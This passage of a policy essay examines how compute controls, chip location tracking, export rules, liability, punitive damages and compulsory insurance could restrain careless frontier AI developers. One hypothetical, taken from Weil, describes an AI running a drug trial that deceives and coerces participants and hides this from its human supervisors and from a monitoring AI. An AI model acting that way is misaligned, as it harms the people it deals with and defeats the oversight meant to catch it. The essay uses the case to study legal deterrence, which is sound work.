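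California's ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without this exception, developers might avoid saying anything useful about uncertain risks. But the exception also means that the ban works best against a developer that knows its system is dangerous and lies about it. A developer that underestimates the risk on reasonable grounds can state its estimate without violating the ban, and the winner's curse suggests that such a developer may well be in the lead.

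## Can control over computing hardware reach a developer that ignores the rules?

A developer can hide a failed test from a regulator, but it can't train a frontier model without thousands of specialised chips, which it has to buy or rent from another company. That company can refuse to supply them, and a government can order it to refuse, whether or not the developer agrees.

Two papers worked out this idea in detail, and both credit earlier work by Hwang. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Suppliers can withhold a physical chip, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model. Regulators can count chips and operations. Very few companies supply the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan,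 made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, took on a harder problem, which is how an inspector could tell what a company had used its chips for. He assumes that the company will break a rule whenever it can still appear to comply. His design has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory.
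2. The developer keeps records of every training run, and the inspector checks that the recorded runs would have produced the snapshots.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The inspector only has to examine a random sample of the company's chips. If a share f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and every chip in the run saved a snapshot, the chance that a sample of k chips includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^k. A 95% chance of detection takes a sample of 22 chips if the run used 13% of the company's chips and 299 if it used 1%, so large violations are much easier to catch than small ones. Shavit presents the system as a design with unsolved technical problems, and nobody has built all of it.

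### How large is a run of 10^26 operations?

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Assuming a training run achieves a plausible 40% of that speed, each chip performs about 7.8 × 10^19 operations a day. A run at the threshold would therefore take about 1.29 million chip-days, or 12,900 chips for 100 days. The same run would take about 28,900 of the older H100 chips over the same period. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the B200 cluster would draw about 26 megawatts, enough for an electricity company to notice.

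Algorithms also improve, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year. The table shows what a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today, if efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year.

| Years from now | Operations (threefold) | B200s for 100 days (threefold) | Operations (sixfold) | B200s for 100 days (sixfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 12,900 | 10^26 | 12,900 |
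| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4,300 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,400 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 480 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 60 |

If the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, increasingly capable models will fall below it. After two years of threefold annual improvement, a run just under the limit would be equivalent to about 9 × 10^26 of today's operations. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but after three years of sixfold annual improvement it would be looking for 60 chips, which fit in a single rack.

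The threshold works better for covering the leading developers, because they also benefit from better algorithms and keep building larger clusters. It can also delay developers who are kept below it. A developer limited to a hundredth of the threshold would take about 4.2 years to match what 10^26 operations can achieve today if algorithms improve at the slower rate, and 2.6 years at the faster one.

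### From reports to locks

Governments and suppliers have a range of controls available, listed here from the least intrusive to the most.

| Mechanism | Who must cooperate | What it detects | What it can stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting above a threshold | Developers, or the cloud providers that rent chips to them | Large runs, if the reports are honest | Nothing directly | California attaches duties to runs above 10^26 operations |
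| Customer checks | Cloud providers and chip suppliers | Who is renting chips | Rental to barred customers | In force in US rules, for customers tied to certain countries |
| Registries and location checks | Chip makers and owners | Where chips are | Nothing directly | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips; a US bill is pending |
| Export controls | Chip makers, manufacturers and exporters | Sales that need a licence | Delivery to barred buyers | In force in the US since 2022 |
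| Chips that attest or limit their own use | Chip makers and a licensing body | What a chip has run | Unlicensed use | Some chips can prove their identity; operating licences are only a proposal |

Reporting relies most on the developer, so it is weakest against a neglectful one. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud providers should also report large training runs, which would give the regulator a second account to compare with the developer's. But a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider, so regulators would have to look at chip purchases and electricity use instead. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

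A US rule on remote access made customer checks much stricter when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Previously, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips might still rent them in another country. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives such customers more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of full speed.

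The rule also handles refusals to disclose information better than a voluntary scheme can. A data centre that won't identify its customers may not get its chips, because the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it first, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already installed can also need a new licence if their use changes.

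The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had asked Congress to extend its authority.

The rule's larger weakness for worst-case safety is that it selects developers by nationality. It covers both Z.ai, which answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and DeepSeek, which didn't. It doesn't cover xAI or Mistral, though both have failing grades.

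### Finding a chip after its sale

A registry records who owns each chip, and a location check tests whether the chip is at its registered location. The most practical check measures how long the chip takes to reply to a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server at a known place sends the signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after one millisecond means the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it arrive sooner.

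Estimates of the location check's accuracy range from about 50 miles to about 20 miles at best, a figure that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to the research centre CSET. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from China. The check doesn't reveal who is using the chip, and it can't track a chip that is still in a crate. A smuggler with physical access might also extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer the check from another machine. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware, and they correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

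IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a location verification system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even so, the industry did not adopt it willingly. In March 2026 a trade association that includes Nvidia called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had meanwhile told him in private that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

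On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where chips are. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date and described no penalties. At the time of the announcement, Congress was close to making tracking compulsory and US authorities were investigating one of Nvidia's customers, Megaspeed, over suspected smuggling. Suppliers can evidently be as slow as developers to adopt a cheap precaution until someone pressures them.

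The legal requirement is in the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The Act would require a location or inventory check for advanced chips that leave the country, but it would not track the chips that a careless American developer uses at home.

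### Cutting off supply

Export controls can stop a delivery. They can also apply at the factory, which matters if a developer designs its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for manufacturers and packaging companies. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the chip designer has approval, and the November rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

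A developer that loses its supplier keeps the chips it has, so it falls behind gradually. If its rivals' compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of the race, a developer that starts level with them and can't buy more has a quarter of their compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. That would severely hurt a company that wants to lead, but it wouldn't prevent a dangerous run that the existing chips could handle.

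Smuggling weakens the penalty. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) put the number of advanced chips evading US controls at tens of thousands a year. A developer that could gather a year's worth might have enough for a single run at California's threshold. A run ten times as large would take about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, and that many chips would be much harder to smuggle or hide. The trade has continued, and C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through universities and through shipments via Southeast Asia.

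Chip exports that a government permits can matter more than smuggling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, according to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If all of them performed like H100s, they could support about 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of the H200, the chip at the centre of the policy.

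### Chips that refuse to run

The most intrusive option is to build limits into the chips themselves. Sastry and colleagues discuss versions that include physical limits on how many chips can work together, remote shut-off, and a requirement that several parties approve a large training run. If these worked, a government could stop a developer that already had its chips, which no other mechanism on the list can do directly.

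In 2025, Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act would only require a way to locate chips, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster intends to introduce a stricter proposal in 2027, which would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting.

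### Getting the ability without the training run

A developer can evade a training limit by splitting the work across data centres. Reaching 28,900 H100s with 750 at each site would take 39 data centres, all exchanging data during training. This would break the US rule, which counts data centres together if they share workloads, but someone would have to notice that they were connected. Training methods that need less communication would make the connection harder to notice, and would also make any built-in limit on networking between chips less effective.

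A developer may find it simpler to use someone else's model than to train its own. Shavit warns that once a model exists, people can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. If the best open models are six months behind the frontier, a training threshold delays a careless developer by about six months, far less than the 2.6 to 4.2 years calculated above. Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, can also transfer some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute. Distillation looks like an ordinary small training run to an inspector who only counts operations.

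Developers can also get more capability from a model after training, by giving it more computing time for each task or running many copies together. This doesn't add to the size of the training run, so a training threshold wouldn't restrict it, though a cap on the total number of chips still would. It is also harder to distinguish from normal business, since a company serving millions of customers already runs many copies of its model.

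These gaps matter less for a developer trying to be first to a new level of ability, because it has nobody to copy from and probably needs the largest cluster it can get. Hardware controls are therefore better suited to restraining a neglectful developer that is in the lead than one that is following.

### Why scale is easier to control than conduct

Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Careful and careless training are just as hard to tell apart. A chip count can show that a company ran 10^26 operations, but not whether anyone tested the result for sabotage or read the monitor's alerts. Even a limit on the share of compute spent on research is harder to check than a limit on the total, because the same chips can do research and serve customers. The common rule in Gan's model is a limit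 of this kind.

Shavit's system could check more than the size of a training run. With the developer's records, an inspector could find out whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, or test the finished model for a forbidden ability. But more detailed rules require more help from the developer. Suppliers can cap chip deliveries without the developer's help, while a limit on the size of a run requires working logs and access for inspectors, and a rule about training data also requires complete records. Records on a chip can't show whether a manager would delay a release after a bad test.

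A limit on scale can still reduce risk when the developer is careless, because it keeps that developer from building the most powerful systems. But it also restricts careful developers, and it does not make the models it permits any safer.

Governments could supply chips only to companies that meet safety conditions. Shavit suggests, for example, that permission for a risky training run could depend on better security or more access for auditors. Withholding chips would increase the penalty for neglect, since losing the next generation of chips would probably hurt a frontier developer more than the EU's maximum fine. But it would not make neglect easier to detect. Auditors would still have to supply the evidence, which US controls don't currently require.

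### Surveillance and concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues warn that control of compute could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable.

The main answer to privacy concerns is to leave small-scale computing alone. A rule about clusters of 12,900 chips doesn't affect anyone's home computer, and Shavit rejects policing personal computers as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". His design also lets an inspector work with coded fingerprints of a model instead of the model itself. This answer is convincing as long as dangerous models need enormous clusters. It becomes less so if a regulator lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, because universities and small companies would then face inspection too.

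Concentrated power is the more serious objection. An authority that decides who gets chips could reward its allies, punish its critics or reserve the strongest AI for itself. Sastry and colleagues recommend restricting such controls to risks that justify action in advance, reviewing them regularly, and giving the people affected procedural protections. Requiring several parties to approve a decision would also make abuse harder. A defender could add that a few companies already decide who gets scarce chips, and that public rules might make those decisions more accountable. All of this assumes a government that respects its own safeguards. (Agreements between states would need further protections, which Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers.)

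Buyers may also distrust chips that a foreign government can track. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Such suspicions could push customers towards suppliers that offer no controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the owner would control the tracking software and that its workings would be open. It also quotes a clause saying that the bill cannot be read as requiring a "kill switch". Leaving out a kill switch should reassure honest buyers and deny hackers an obvious target, but officials who trace a chip to a reckless developer will have no way to switch it off.

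## Can liability and insurance make neglect costly?

Hardware controls can limit the size of a careless developer's models, but they don't make the developer careful. Liability might, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and no regulator has to tell it how. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers take too many risks because other people bear most of the harm, and that the obvious remedy is to make developers pay for it.

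A company that cares only about money will take a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × damages the company would pay

If a company is liable for accidents, a $10 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.8% saves the company $20 million in expected damages, so it installs the safeguard. But the company uses its own estimate of the probability and counts only the damages it could pay. In the worst cases, both figures may be far too low.

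### Negligence or strict liability?

Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the developer took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil prefers strict liability, partly because courts then don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Strict liability also rewards a company for inventing new safeguards, whereas negligence only requires established ones. Van der Merwe and his colleagues worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. If AI development also benefits outsiders, he would rather subsidise it directly than let developers impose risks without paying for them.

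Negligence liability is weaker when a whole industry is careless. Courts usually judge a company against the best practice in its industry, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If no developer monitors its agents properly, failing to do so may not count as negligence.

A developer that doesn't believe in the risk is a problem under either rule. The table shows what the $10 million safeguard is worth to developers with different beliefs. It assumes a court would find a developer without the safeguard negligent and hold it liable for any accident.

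| Developer's estimate of the risk without the safeguard | Value of the safeguard under strict liability | Value under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | $20 million | $100 million |
| 0.2% | $4 million | $20 million |
| 0.01% | $0.2 million | $1 million |

The safeguard is worth more to a developer under negligence than under strict liability because installing it removes all liability, including for accidents that happen anyway. A moderately sceptical developer would therefore install it only under negligence. This advantage disappears if victims have to prove that the safeguard would have prevented their accident, as courts normally require. A developer that puts the risk at a hundredth of its true level would not install it under either rule.

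### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of damages doesn't fully deter it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, damages would be $10 trillion. A developer with $1 trillion in assets would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of that, and would pay nothing for any further harm.

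Liability therefore gives a company too little incentive to make a catastrophe less likely, and it can give none at all to make one less severe, as Gloor's "graceful fails" are meant to do. A precaution that halves the probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe is worth only a tenth as much to this company as to society. If the precaution instead halves the harm, to $5 trillion, it is worth nothing to the company, which still loses everything it has.

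Human extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Liability also deters a developer less if its assets can't cover the harm and it underestimates the risk, and these two effects multiply. A developer that would pay for a tenth of the harm, and believes the probability is a hundredth of its true level, takes account of only a thousandth of the expected harm.

Some of the harm from careless development isn't legally recoverable. Weil imagines Meta releasing an open model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which pushes OpenAI to rush out a system that hurts people. He thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable, and he makes the same point about race effects in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI. A neglectful developer could therefore make its rivals less careful, as in the race models, without paying for the consequences.

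### Punitive damages for near misses

Most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, as Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. His solution is to charge developers for a catastrophe that nearly happened, while they can still pay. He later illustrated this with an AI that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The AI can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI that monitors it. The drug then injures 100 participants, who sue. The court calculates damages as follows:

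1. Each participant suffered $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages are $10 million.
2. Deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion.
3. The court adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per participant.

If damages for smaller harms reflected the risk of catastrophe, they could influence even a developer that dismisses that risk. Its leaders may think human extinction is science fiction but still expect their AI agents to deceive or injure somebody eventually. When that happens, the award would depend on the jury's estimate of the catastrophic risk, not the leaders'.

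The sum is high enough only if a dangerous deployment almost always leads to a lawsuit like this one. If only one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion to deter developers as much, and some of them couldn't pay that either.

There are legal obstacles too. US courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and hesitate to approve awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts and legislatures both have the power to change these rules.

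Trout (2024) doubts that the idea would work even if courts allowed it. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, he argues that small harms linked to catastrophic risk may be hard to find and that courts' estimates of the link would vary widely. Companies might then decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He is right, but a developer has to predict the award before deployment, when it knows much less than the jury will.

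Weil accepts that the scheme fails if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warning shots, meaning smaller failures that reveal the danger. In the discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk, so he would base the award largely on how closely preventing the small harm is linked to preventing the large one. A neglectful developer is particularly likely to choose the cheaper fix of preventing only the small harm, since it doesn't believe in the larger danger.

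The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which did limited damage, suggests that warning shots happen. But to apply Weil's formula, a court would have to estimate how likely OpenAI's agents were to cause a catastrophe, and expert witnesses could give vastly different estimates.

### Lessons from nuclear power

The nuclear industry also faced the risk of rare accidents that could bankrupt any company. Using it as a model, Trout proposed in 2024 that frontier developers be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, not its customers or suppliers. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to insure against it.

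The US Price–Anderson Act of 1957 created a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe its three layers in round figures:

1. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million.
2. The nuclear industry as a whole pays roughly the next $13 billion. Each operator contributes after an accident, even one at somebody else's plant.
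3. The government takes responsibility for harm beyond that.

(The second figure has since risen. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusted the maximum contribution for inflation, to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion for 95 reactors.)

The second layer gives every operator a financial interest in its rivals' safety. The industry also has its own inspectors, at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one company ignored their warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the liability cover, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts premiums according to their inspections.

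Trout wants insurance to be compulsory, partly because developers are somewhat judgment-proof and partly because of the winner's curse. A premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill a developer must pay now, whether or not it believes in the risk.

A mandate also prevents adverse selection. Take the invented industry in which four companies each have a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20% risk, and suppose that each wants $2 billion of insurance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit:

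- Expected claims are $20 million a year for each careful company and $400 million for the careless one.
- An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each company the average, $96 million.
- If insurance is voluntary, the careful companies find this too expensive and drop out. The insurer then has to charge the careless company $400 million, which that company refuses to pay because it thinks its risk is tiny.
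- If insurance is compulsory, all five stay, and $96 million each is enough.

But a uniform premium doesn't make neglect costly. Each careful company pays $76 million more than its own risk justifies, and the careless one pays $304 million less. Carelessness becomes expensive only if the insurer can recognise it, in which case the careless company pays $380 million a year more than each of the others.

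### Should liability have a limit?

Weil rejects Price–Anderson as a model because its limit on liability leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks such a limit might make sense for nuclear plants, since regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest catastrophes.

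Trout replies that a company's liability is already limited to what it can pay. A legal limit well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company responsible for more than it is now. He expects raising the limit far beyond $200 billion would mostly make developers do less, without making them more careful. Doing less could be a good result for a technology that might cause a worldwide catastrophe, so this is a weak argument for a limit.

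Trout proposed a government programme to deal with harms that no private insurer could cover. Developers would pay a fee before every training run above a compute threshold. The fee would depend on a regular survey in which experts and developers estimate the risk. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted and in theory encourages honesty. Developers would still have a reason to play down the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee.

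Under this programme, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would justify a fee of about $1 billion. The fee is a tax on risk, and it could work even for extinction because the government collects it in advance. It can't compensate anyone for extinction, and Trout notes that governments too would be unable to pay damages for such a disaster. State-backed compensation also risks letting companies keep the profits while the public absorbs the losses, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Charging developers in advance reduces that risk, but only if the fee reflects the danger they create.

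### Would insurance change how a rich developer behaves?

In a 2025 article, Trout revises his view of why insurance is useful. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and asks which AI developers would fail if they suddenly owed that much. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would easily survive. Many start-ups probably would not, and it was unclear whether OpenAI would, given its mid-2025 finances. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since then, which supports his conclusion that being judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) isn't the main problem for the leading developers.

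This is consistent with the example of the $10 trillion catastrophe because the two concern different amounts of damage. No developer could fully pay trillions of dollars in damages, and insurance barely changes that. For a company with $1 trillion, adding $20 billion of cover raises the share of the $10 trillion it can pay from 10% to 10.2%.

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks other problems matter more, including the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals share the benefits of safety research. A disaster at one company could also ruin every company's reputation. Insurers could help by inspecting developers, requiring precautions, and funding research that benefits the whole industry.

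Insurance can also create moral hazard, making companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents. It improves safety overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and Trout argues that whether they do depends on how the mandate is designed.

| Feature | Mandate likely to achieve little | Mandate likely to improve safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and their business customers | The few developers at the frontier |
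| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | Not allowed for dangers such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer that isn't the developer's own subsidiary |

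The ban on subsidiaries matters because a company that insures itself gains no outside inspector. But private insurers would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. The government would threaten to make commercial insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't form one. He prefers a mutual because it would have access to the developers' expertise and more reason to invest in preventing accidents.

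Premiums alone would probably not slow a leading developer. Trout reports from his conversations with insurers that policies of up to a few hundred million dollars would likely cost 6–10% of the maximum payout. If the 10% rate also applied to $2 billion of cover, the premium would be $200 million a year, or 0.4% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. By comparison, a one-month lead was worth about $8 billion in the earlier example of a race for a $500 billion prize.

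An insurer's power to refuse cover could matter much more. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it found an insurer it could afford or raised enough money from investors to insure itself. Trout worries that a lack of available insurance could halt AI development completely. But an insurer that can never refuse cover has little influence over a company rich enough to pay any premium. A mutual owned by a handful of rivals might also find it awkward to refuse one of its largest members, although the other members would gain commercially if it did.

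Trout discusses an objection from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can price the risk of a particular AI company. Cyber insurers have struggled with a similar task. He admits the difficulty but thinks premiums could at least depend on the size of a company's operations, and that insurers could require specific precautions. Premiums based on size would make every developer scale back a little, but a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one of the same size.

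Insurers' record with other catastrophes is mixed. Trout finds that they have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but that terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic took them by surprise. They seem to cope better with dangers they have already identified, so he suggests that a mandate could require them to look for new ones. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund the article.)

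### The insurance market in 2026

Insurers are mostly trying to limit their exposure to AI. Many existing policies cover AI accidents because they don't mention them. Since January 2026, new standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policies for US insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Several large insurers have also written their own exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) reports that US regulators have approved over 80% of these exclusions.

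A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures, for up to $50 million, or 0.005% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think cover for ordinary business risks could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers share incident data and agree on standards and tests. They expect catastrophic risks to need separate arrangements, such as a mutual insurer and a government guarantee, and advise insurers to exclude any such risks that their current policies cover by accident.

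Catastrophic AI risks fit the usual conditions of insurability poorly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists these conditions, which include losses that happen by chance, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium acceptable to both sides. A loss of control over AI has no obvious upper limit, and researchers disagree too much about its probability for insurers and customers to agree on a premium.

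Insurers may also underestimate the danger. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only a fifth of businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. In a competitive market, the insurer that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest premium, and a careless developer may well choose it. This is one reason Trout wants a mandate to exclude financially weak insurers.

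### Courts and legislation

Court cases about AI have so far involved much smaller harms than a catastrophe. They have progressed from a dispute over a refund policy that a chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product liability claims. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was a defective product.

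Legislators have started to make liability claims easier. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a defective product harmed them, but not that the company was at fault. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law. Neither measure requires developers to insure against catastrophe or pay extra for near misses.

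Courts could develop some of the proposed remedies without a new law, but others need a legislature.

| Remedy | Who could introduce it | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Already exists | After harm, if the developer took too little care |
| Strict liability | Courts or legislatures | After harm, regardless of care |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Courts or legislatures | After a smaller harm that could have been much worse |
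| Compulsory insurance | Legislatures | Every year, before any harm |
| Government risk fee | Legislatures | Before each large training run |

The remedies that charge a developer before anything goes wrong depend least on what it believes about the risk, but they require legislation. Weil wants legislation even where courts could act, because case law might develop too slowly for companies to know what to expect.

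The nuclear industry had a reason to accept such a law. Price–Anderson helped electricity companies get the insurance they needed before they would invest in nuclear plants, which insurers had initially refused to cover. AI developers, by contrast, are already building their most powerful systems without catastrophe insurance. A law requiring it would make them pay for something they have managed without, and those that think the risk is negligible have the most reason to oppose such a law.

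## Are governments also negligent in the worlds where developers are?

Compulsory insurance, like any other mandate, needs a government willing to impose it. If whatever makes developers careless also makes governments careless, moving effort from research to regulation would only move the adoption paradox from companies to legislatures. This common-cause objection is probably the best argument against relying on mandates.

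Governments and developers may both be negligent because most people in power think the danger is exaggerated, in which case neither a chief executive nor a president will give up much to reduce it. Fear of a rival is another possible cause, because a government that wants its own companies to win has a reason to excuse them from anything that slows them down. Careless developers can also influence governments directly by spending money to prevent regulation.

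The example with three possible worlds shows how much this matters. As before, the percentages are invented, and the measure halves the risk of catastrophe wherever developers use it. Any mandate a government enacts is fully effective.

| | Careful world | Mixed world | Neglectful world | Average chance | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary adoption | 90% | 50% | 10% | 62% | 2.1 points |
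| Mandate, if governments neglect risk where developers do | 70% | 50% | 10% | 52% | 2.0 points |
| Mandate, if the link is weaker | 60% | 40% | 30% | 48% | 2.7 points |

The first mandate is no better than voluntary adoption. The second is slightly less likely to pass overall but removes over a third more risk than the first. If its chances of passing in the other two worlds stay at 60% and 40%, the second mandate is better than voluntary adoption once its chance of passing in the neglectful world exceeds about 18%.

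A mandate can also add to voluntary adoption instead of replacing it. If the two are independent within each world, voluntary adoption removes 3.1 points together with the first mandate and 3.9 together with the second. So a mandate could be worth having even if the common cause greatly weakens it. But it adds less if governments act mainly when developers would have acted anyway.

### Federal resistance in the United States

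President Trump has expressed both disbelief in the risk and fear of a rival. In September 2026 he called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*, 2026). *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) quotes his promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He has also opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

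Other governments became less cautious too. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes how democracies moved from emphasising AI's risks in 2023 to emphasising its benefits by 2025. He attributes the change mainly to the Trump administration's influence, but also to international competition, industry pressure and AI's growing success. France changed its position before Trump's re-election. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, had warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Mistral came last in the 2026 safety index.

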